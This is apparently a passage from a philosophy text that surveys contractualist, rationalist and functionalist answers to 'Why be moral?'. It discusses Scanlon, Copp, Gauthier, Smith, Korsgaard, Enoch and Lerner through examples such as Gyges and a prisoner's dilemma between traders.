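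Hieronymi also considers whether other theories could borrow Scanlon's answer. A believer might say that lying is wrong because God forbids it, and add that liars fail to respect the people they lie to. She thinks this addition is harder to justify than it looks. Even if I owe it to God to obey his commands, it does not follow that I owe it to *you*, any more than I owe it to you to do my logic homework properly. The believer would have to show that you could reasonably insist on my obedience.

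### Why should Gyges be reasonable?

Copp argues that Scanlon's answer, which relies heavily on the word "reasonably", only moves the problem. Aurelia asked why it matters that stealing the wallet is wrong. If Scanlon tells her that no one could reasonably reject a principle against stealing, she can ask why it matters what people could reasonably reject.

Copp also doubts that Scanlon can say who is being reasonable. He returns to Gyges, who is plotting to overthrow the king and marry the queen. The king would reject any principle that allowed the plot, and Gyges would reject any that forbade it. Each can see that the other will never agree, so the king's refusal doesn't show that Gyges is the one who has to give way. Comparing what they stand to lose doesn't help either, since each may stand to lose a future of power and love.

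The natural way to break the tie is to say that Gyges has no *right* to the throne. Copp replies that Scanlon cannot say this without arguing in a circle. Scanlon wanted to explain why the plot is wrong by showing that people could reasonably reject principles allowing it, so he cannot appeal to its wrongness to show that rejecting them is reasonable.

Hieronymi replies to objections of this sort that Scanlon must avoid assuming that the act in question is wrong, but may use other moral ideas, such as fairness. He has to use some, because we can only judge one principle while holding others fixed. For example, we cannot decide how much people must give to the needy without some idea of what belongs to whom.

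Scanlon's test can also break the tie without mentioning rights. Copp compares what Gyges and the king would each lose, but Scanlon's test depends on what would happen if people generally accepted the principle. A principle that let Gyges take the throne would also let the next plotter take it from him, so it would not secure the future he wants. A principle against such plots would secure that future for the king. Gyges may trust his magic ring to protect him, but most usurpers have no ring, and Scanlon's test is based on the reasons that anyone in a given position would have.

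So Copp's example does not show that the account is circular. But his worry is still fair, because if we judge every principle by relying on other principles, the whole set may contain moral assumptions that nobody has explained. Scanlon now regards this as the main problem for his theory, and writes that he is "continuing to struggle" with it.

Copp has a further objection, which applies even if everyone agrees about what is reasonable. Gyges might rationally lose interest in finding principles that others could accept, and Copp asks why he should then care what people with that aim would decide. Scanlon could say that he never meant to persuade Gyges. But Aurelia can ask the same question in a friendlier spirit, and Scanlon has to answer that mutual recognition is worth having. That answer works only if she can see the value of mutual recognition without already caring about morality.

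### The friend who would steal a kidney

Rieder doubts that she can. For Scanlon, acting rightly means acting in ways we can justify to others, and mutual recognition means living with others on terms we can justify to them. Rieder says he finds mutual recognition appealing largely because he finds acting rightly appealing. He thinks Scanlon's answer improves on "because it is your duty" by bringing in a relationship, but is still too close to trivial.

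Suppose Aurelia takes the wallet and nobody ever finds out. The old man still smiles at her on the bus, and her neighbours are as friendly as before. She has lost only the ability to justify the theft to him. It is hard to see why that would bother her unless she already cared about treating him rightly.

Rieder looks for a better answer in Scanlon's own remarks about friendship. Scanlon imagines a friend who tells you that he would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Scanlon finds this "unnerving", because it suggests that the friend leaves *your* kidneys alone only because he happens to like you. He uses the example to argue that morality does not threaten friendship, since a true friend also respects you as a person with rights of your own. Rieder concludes instead that if real friendship requires mutual recognition, then anyone who wants friends has a reason to be moral that does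 not presuppose any concern for morality.

Rieder then argues that the kidney thief is so unnerving because friends are in a good position to hurt us. They know our secrets, and we let down our guard with them. The same is true of lovers and anyone else we are close to, so he extends the argument to intimacy in general. We all have good reason to be intimate only with people whose respect for us does not depend on their liking us. If we want others to let us get close to them, we have reason to be that kind of person ourselves.

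Rieder claims only that living on terms others can accept makes intimate relationships more likely. It would be too strong to say that immoral people cannot have them, since Scanlon himself mentions Achilles and Patroclus, whose friendship may not have involved respect for people in general. If you are thirsty and there is a water cooler down the hall, you have a reason to walk to it even if you could get water elsewhere. Rieder thinks you similarly have a reason to become someone others can trust.

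One might object that people keep their distance only from kidney thieves they know about. A thief who kept quiet about his views could have plenty of close friends. Rieder's argument therefore seems to give us a reason to *appear* trustworthy, which is the difficulty Glaucon raised about justice. Rieder could reply that it is hard to hide one's character from a husband or wife for thirty years. That is probably true of most people, but good liars would still have a weaker reason to be trustworthy.

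Rieder himself raises two other problems. One is that intimacy is too external to morality. We would be dismayed if a woman told us she had never murdered anyone because doing so might affect her relationship with her partner. The other is that some people would have no such reason to be moral. A man who belongs to a hated minority, or who is simply insufferable, may find that nobody will let him get close however well he behaves. Rieder suggests that such people might still gain something by removing one obstacle to intimacy, but he does not rely on this.

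### One answer or two?

Rieder concludes that no single reason can meet all of Scanlon's requirements, so he proposes using both. Good people act on the value of mutual recognition, which is worth having for its own sake. If someone asks what makes living that way attractive, apart from its being moral, we can say that it helps people have intimate relationships. The woman who has never murdered anyone doesn't need to think about her partner. The man nobody will befriend still has a reason to be moral, because the value of mutual recognition doesn't depend on whether it brings him friends.

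This is partly right, because the reason that explains why a way of life is worth having need not be the one people act on from day to day. Gerritsen similarly holds that someone saving a child from a pond should be thinking of the child's life, even if his reason to comply with morality in general is that it serves his own preferences. If she is right, we can't reject an answer to "Why be moral?" simply because it would make a bad motive.

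But Prichard also argued, in *Duty and Interest*, that an appeal to advantage gives the wrong explanation of why we ought to do something, whatever our motives for doing it. This is partly why the woman's reply dismays us. The effect on her relationships does not seem to be why she ought not to kill people, even if she never thinks about that effect.

Rieder can answer that he only wants to show that a moral life is appealing from the outside, since Scanlon's test already explains why murder is wrong. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but Aurelia asked a different question, which was why the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it. Scanlon hoped to find one value that would be both clearly moral and clearly important to someone outside morality. Rieder gives up that hope and divides the problem into two easier ones.

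If the man nobody will befriend asks why he should be moral, Rieder cannot tell him that it will bring him intimacy, because it won't. Rieder can only say that mutual recognition is worth having for its own sake. That is Scanlon's answer, and Rieder objected that it appeals mainly to people who already care about acting rightly.

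## Whether rationality can ground an agent's moral values

Scanlon's answer works best for people who already want to be on good terms with others. Some philosophers have therefore tried to base morality on the ability to act for reasons, which every agent has, whatever he or she values. If they succeed, even Gyges has a reason to be moral.

Copp helps to show what such an argument has to do by distinguishing two meanings of "Why be moral?" Once Aurelia accepts that morality forbids her to take the old man's wallet, she may still ask whether it is *rational* to do what morality requires. She can ask this without doubting that morality has its own way of justifying acts. Beethoven's change from a minor key to a major one near the end of a string quartet may have made good musical sense, but it would hardly have been rational if a powerful man had threatened to kill him for it. Aurelia can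 likewise grant that morality justifies warning the old man and still ask whether it would be rational to warn him.

Aurelia may instead be asking why moral considerations justify anything at all, which is the question Lyra's treehouse rule raised. Copp imagines announcing that "moon-love" requires everyone to go dancing in public at midnight whenever the moon is full. He wins some followers, who "justify" their dancing by citing the full moon. If so, Aurelia wants to know why "it would be wrong" is a better reason than "there is a full moon".

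Many philosophers assume that a reason can justify an act only if it would be irrational to ignore that reason. If they are right, a proof that it is irrational to ignore morality would answer both of Aurelia's questions. David Gauthier, Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard have made the best-known attempts at such a proof.

### Gauthier on why cooperation pays

Gauthier begins with people who want only to satisfy their own preferences. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to justify complying with moral principles by appealing only to instrumental rationality.

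Suppose two traders in different cities agree to exchange goods by post. Each values his own goods at 1 and the other's at 3. If both send their parcels, each ends up with 3. If neither does, each keeps 1. If only one sends, he is left with 0 and the other has 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader does better by keeping his goods whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other sends, 1 rather than 0 if he doesn't), but both do worse if both keep their goods than if both send them.

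A conditional cooperator sends his parcel if he expects the other trader to send his. He gives up the chance to get 4 by cheating, but other cooperators, who avoid known cheats, will trade with him. Whether he does better than a cheat depends on how well traders can tell cooperators from cheats. Suppose half of all traders are conditional cooperators and the rest always cheat. Two cooperators recognise each other nine times in ten, a cheat fools a cooperator one time in ten, and otherwise both sides keep their goods. Cooperators then average 1.85 per meeting and cheats 1.15. If cooperators recognise each other six times in ten and cheats fool them four times in ten, cheats do better, averaging 1.6 to the cooperators' 1.4.

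So becoming a conditional cooperator can benefit an agent. But once a cooperator's partner has posted his parcel, the cooperator can send his own goods and end up with 3, or keep them and end up with 4. Gauthier says he should send them, because it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Copp doubts this because, if maximizing is what matters, it is not clear why the benefits of *adopting* a disposition should justify an act that fails to maximize.

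Suppose an eccentric millionaire offers you a fortune to become someone who bites her nails until they bleed. It might be rational to accept, but it wouldn't follow that biting your nails was rational. Gauthier could reply that you can't get the fortune without the biting, just as the trader can't have willing partners without being someone who really sends his parcels. That explains why the trader should want to be such a person, but not what he gains by sending this parcel.

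In later essays, collected in *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier gave up the view that rational people maximize their own utility. He came to think it rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because rational people aim at outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. On this view, it is rational both to adopt the disposition to cooperate and to act on it. But Gauthier had hoped to convince people who cared only about their own preferences, and such people will ask why they should accept the new theory.

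Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, objects instead that Gauthier's argument applies only to people whose dispositions others can detect, and so implies that many normal adults have no moral obligations. Gyges, whose ring makes him invisible, is an extreme example of someone the argument doesn't cover.

### Smith on what ideal agents would want

Smith's own theory, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), was that you have reason to do what an ideally rational version of yourself would want you to do. This ideal self is fully informed and has coherent desires. It serves as an adviser, not an example to copy. Suppose a man wants only pleasure, and an apple would give him more of it in the long run than a chocolate would, but he can resist the chocolate only by pinching himself. His ideal self would eat the apple without needing to pinch himself. But if the pinching hurt the man enough,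 his ideal self would advise him to have the chocolate.

A coherent sadist might have an ideal self who advises cruelty. To avoid this, Smith added that people have reasons only if all possible ideally rational agents would converge on the same basic desires. Agreement among actual people isn't enough. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people who wanted something else would have had different duties.

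Smith expected convergence because he thought better moral arguments would gradually bring people's beliefs, and with them their desires, into agreement. He now calls this part of the book a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments carefully, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say which of them has reasoned ideally, we need to know whose starting points are credible. We cannot settle that by asking which ones lead to the truth about what is desirable, because Smith was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there is such a truth.

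Smith's new argument starts from the idea of an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for judging them. A good parasite, for instance, is good at living off its host. Agents have desires and act to satisfy them, so we can rank agents too. He thinks the best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if their circumstances changed.

A woman may lose this ability if she spends at thirty the money she will need for her plans at sixty, or if other people get in her way. She would be more secure if everyone, including her, wanted to help people have the abilities they need to pursue their aims and wanted not to interfere with them. Smith concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires but can otherwise want anything. This is a much narrower convergence than he defended in 1994, and he admits that it leaves the content and weight of our moral reasons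 "extremely vague". He suggests that people can make them more precise by agreeing on social rules.

The argument explains why Gyges should want other people not to interfere with him, but it is less clear why he needs a desire not to interfere with them. Smith answers that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, and the standard that protects her from them also applies to her. But someone who hasn't already accepted a common standard may see no reason to judge himself by it. We can also rank parasites without supposing that anyone has a reason to become a better parasite, so Smith needs to explain why the standard for agents is different. Copp made a similar objection to the earlier theory, asking why it should matter to him if his ideal self perversely wanted him to support the John Birch Society, a far-right American group.

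### Korsgaard on valuing rational agency

In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures given at Cambridge, Korsgaard (1992) tries to show that we have already accepted the standard. *Valuing humanity* reconstructs the argument, beginning with the fact that people can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. They therefore need reasons, which they find in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves.

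Suppose a music teacher gets up early to prepare a lesson because she is a teacher. She could give up teaching, but she could not give up *every* identity of this kind, because she would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs some identity because she is a rational agent who has to decide what to do. So if she values anything, Korsgaard argues, she must also value being a rational agent. Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes Korsgaard as saying that things are important because they are important to us, and that "we must therefore take ourselves to be important".

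The next step extends the argument from the teacher's own agency to everyone's. If her aims are worth pursuing because a rational agent has chosen them, other people's aims seem to be worth pursuing too. An egoist will say that she values her agency because it is *hers*. Korsgaard replies that reasons are by nature shareable. David Sussman, in a chapter of Himmelmann and Louden's *Why Be Moral?* (2015), objects that this ideal is too impersonal to leave the agent a character he could recognise as his own.

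Copp grants both steps for the sake of argument. Gyges, who wants power and love, would then be committed to valuing rational agency as such, although he does not value it. If he abandons his plot, he gives up something he wants for the sake of something he is only committed to valuing. Copp asks why that would make sense. Korsgaard can say that Gyges is inconsistent if he goes ahead, but she still has to explain why consistency should outweigh a kingdom.

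David Enoch raises a more general problem in *Shmagency Revisited*, a chapter of Brady (2011), *New Waves in Metaethics*. He imagines "shmagents", who lack whatever is essential to agency but are otherwise as much like agents as possible. If Korsgaard tells someone that he must respect certain principles or he will not count as an agent, he can ask why he shouldn't be a shmagent instead. Similarly, a woman who moves chess pieces around because she likes how they look has no reason to obey the rules just because she wouldn't be playing chess if she broke them.

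Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that a person cannot quit being an agent the way she can quit playing chess, because even suicide is an act. David Velleman, who thinks all agents aim to make sense of themselves, adds that anyone who asks for a reason to have this aim shows that she already has it.

Enoch answers that "you do care" is no reply to "why should I care?" He describes himself as a reluctant patriot who thinks patriotism is unjustified but cannot help caring how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He adds that it doesn't matter if the person asking the question defeats herself. A philosopher who wrote a paper arguing that philosophers should stop writing papers would have chosen an embarrassing format, but her arguments might still be good.

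This is a strong objection to the claim that we ought to value agency because we cannot avoid it. Enoch also points out a difficulty for any theory of this kind. Building more into the idea of an agent lets us get more guidance out of it, but makes it harder to believe that every agent must be like that. Gyges plans, chooses and acts, and most people would call him an agent whether or not he respects anyone.

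### Why be rational?

If Aurelia can ask why moral considerations justify anything, she can ask the same about rational considerations. Richard Joyce argues in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that she cannot, because anyone who asks for a reason to do something has already accepted practical rationality. On his view, she can ask for a practical reason to care about morality, but it would be incoherent to ask for a practical reason to care about practical reasons.

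Joyce thinks moral claims imply that people have reasons for action whatever their desires and interests are. He also thinks all reasons depend on desires and interests, so he concludes that moral claims are false.

Copp replies that Joyce has misunderstood Aurelia's question. She wants a reason to *believe* that what philosophers call rational justifications really justify acts, not a reason to *do* something, and she can ask for that without assuming that they do. Philosophers also disagree about what practical rationality is. If a theory says it is rational for the trader to send his parcel, it makes sense to ask why he should care about being rational in that way.

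Copp's reply seems right, and it makes deriving morality from rationality much less appealing. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, observes that philosophers keep replacing one word with another in the hope of finding one whose authority nobody can question. They replaced "ought" with "reason", and "reason" with "normative", but each word also has an ordinary use in which it carries no more authority than Lyra's rule. The same is true of "rational", so if moral reasons need support from something else, rational reasons do too.

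### Copp's own proposal

Copp therefore looks for an account of moral authority that does not derive it from rationality. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that people need to live together to get most of the things they value, but tend to quarrel and miss chances to cooperate because their resources and sympathy for each other are limited. A shared moral code reduces this problem. According to Copp, the authoritative code is the one that would reduce it most if people generally accepted it, and torture is wrong because that code forbids it. Moon-love has no authority because it does not solve any problem of this sort. Practical rationality has authority because it helps with a different problem, governing one's own life.

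Copp considers an objection that he traces to Prichard and to Stephen Darwall, who calls it the "wrong kind of reason" objection. We think people *must* fulfill their moral duties and that others may demand it, not merely that fulfilling them is useful. The objection is that the benefits of having a moral code do not seem to explain why we think so. Copp answers that the best code would include a rule against torture and also give people the standing to demand that nobody commit it. His theory explains that standing in the same way as it explains the rule.

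This shows that the theory can include the right rules about blame. Prichard would still say that a prisoner may demand that his torturer stop because of what the torturer is doing to him, not because society runs better when prisoners can make such demands. Copp's best defence is to separate, as Rieder does, the reason people act on from the explanation of why it is a reason. The code requires the torturer to think about the prisoner, and the needs of society explain why the code has authority. But it is hard to believe that the torturer would do nothing wrong if societies happened to need torture. Copp thinks this case will not arise, because he expects the best code to protect individuals much as ordinary morality does.

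He also accepts that his theory does not show that being moral is rational for any particular person. Gyges benefits when other people follow the code, and he may benefit more if he secretly breaks it.

### Justifying values, acting on them and persuading others

These arguments are easier to assess if we separate three things a ground for someone's values might do: justify the values, move the person who has them to act on them, or persuade someone who lacks them. Copp's theory is meant to justify morality, so it does not fail if Gyges ignores it. Fear of prison may move a thief to leave a wallet alone, but it does not explain why stealing is wrong.

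Appeals to personal advantage often motivate and persuade people. Ivar Labukt, another contributor to Himmelmann and Louden's collection, argues that most people gain a good deal from a fairly deep commitment to morality, because they avoid punishment and guilt and give their lives some structure. He admits that this is not true of everyone or in all circumstances.

Suppose a trader values honesty only because it keeps his partners willing to trade with him. He is about to retire, and he owes one last parcel to a stranger who will never be able to tell anyone if it doesn't arrive. Since he no longer needs partners, he has no reason, given what he values, to send it. If he kept the parcel, he wouldn't be giving in to temptation or changing his mind about what matters. He might send it anyway to avoid feeling guilty, but if he would feel guilty about cheating a stranger, he has come to care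 about more than his partners' goodwill.

A person who wants to do the right thing for its own sake does not have this problem. Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, argues that this desire is common and often rational. He imagines Delilah, who owns a factory farm and knows everything about what happens there and how it affects the world, but has never settled whether running it is wrong. She decides to think it through. Lerner says she cannot simply want something like reducing suffering or providing cheap food, because she already knows how to do those things, so she must want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would be rational for her to act on this desire even if she wanted more deeply to get rich.

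One might object that Delilah could care about both the animals and her customers, and be trying to decide which matters more to her. This would explain some moral thinking without any desire to do right as such. This explanation fits less well with Lerner's other example, Painfree, who has never felt pain and thinks it would be fun to torture some puppies. A moral expert tells him that he has never had an experience called pain, and that what it is like bears on whether torturing the puppies would be right. Painfree then agrees to let a sadist show him what pain feels like. He has no idea what pain is, so he cannot already care about it, and he agrees because he wants to avoid doing wrong.

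Lerner thinks most theories of morality have trouble explaining the desire to do right for its own sake. It would be odd to want the taste of Vegemite for its own sake if all you knew about it was that it was salty. Similarly, if wanting to do right for its own sake is rational, people must have some grasp of what rightness is, and it must be worth caring about. Theories that treat rightness as a property whose nature we have yet to discover have trouble with the first requirement. Theories that define rightness by what people would want under ideal conditions have trouble with the second, because it seems strange to care about that for its own sake.

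Copp's theory may face the same difficulty. When Delilah wonders whether her farm is wrong, she does not seem to be asking which code would best help people live together, and if someone told her, she might reasonably ask why that settles the matter. Copp can reply that he is explaining what wrongness is, not what Delilah has in mind, just as a chemist can tell someone who only wants a drink that water is H₂O. But people want water mostly for what it does for them, whereas Delilah wants to do right for its own sake.

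A farmer's desire to do right may lead her to close a profitable farm. But that desire does not guarantee that she will reach the right answer, and it gives her no argument that would persuade a competitor who does not care whether running his own farm is wrong.
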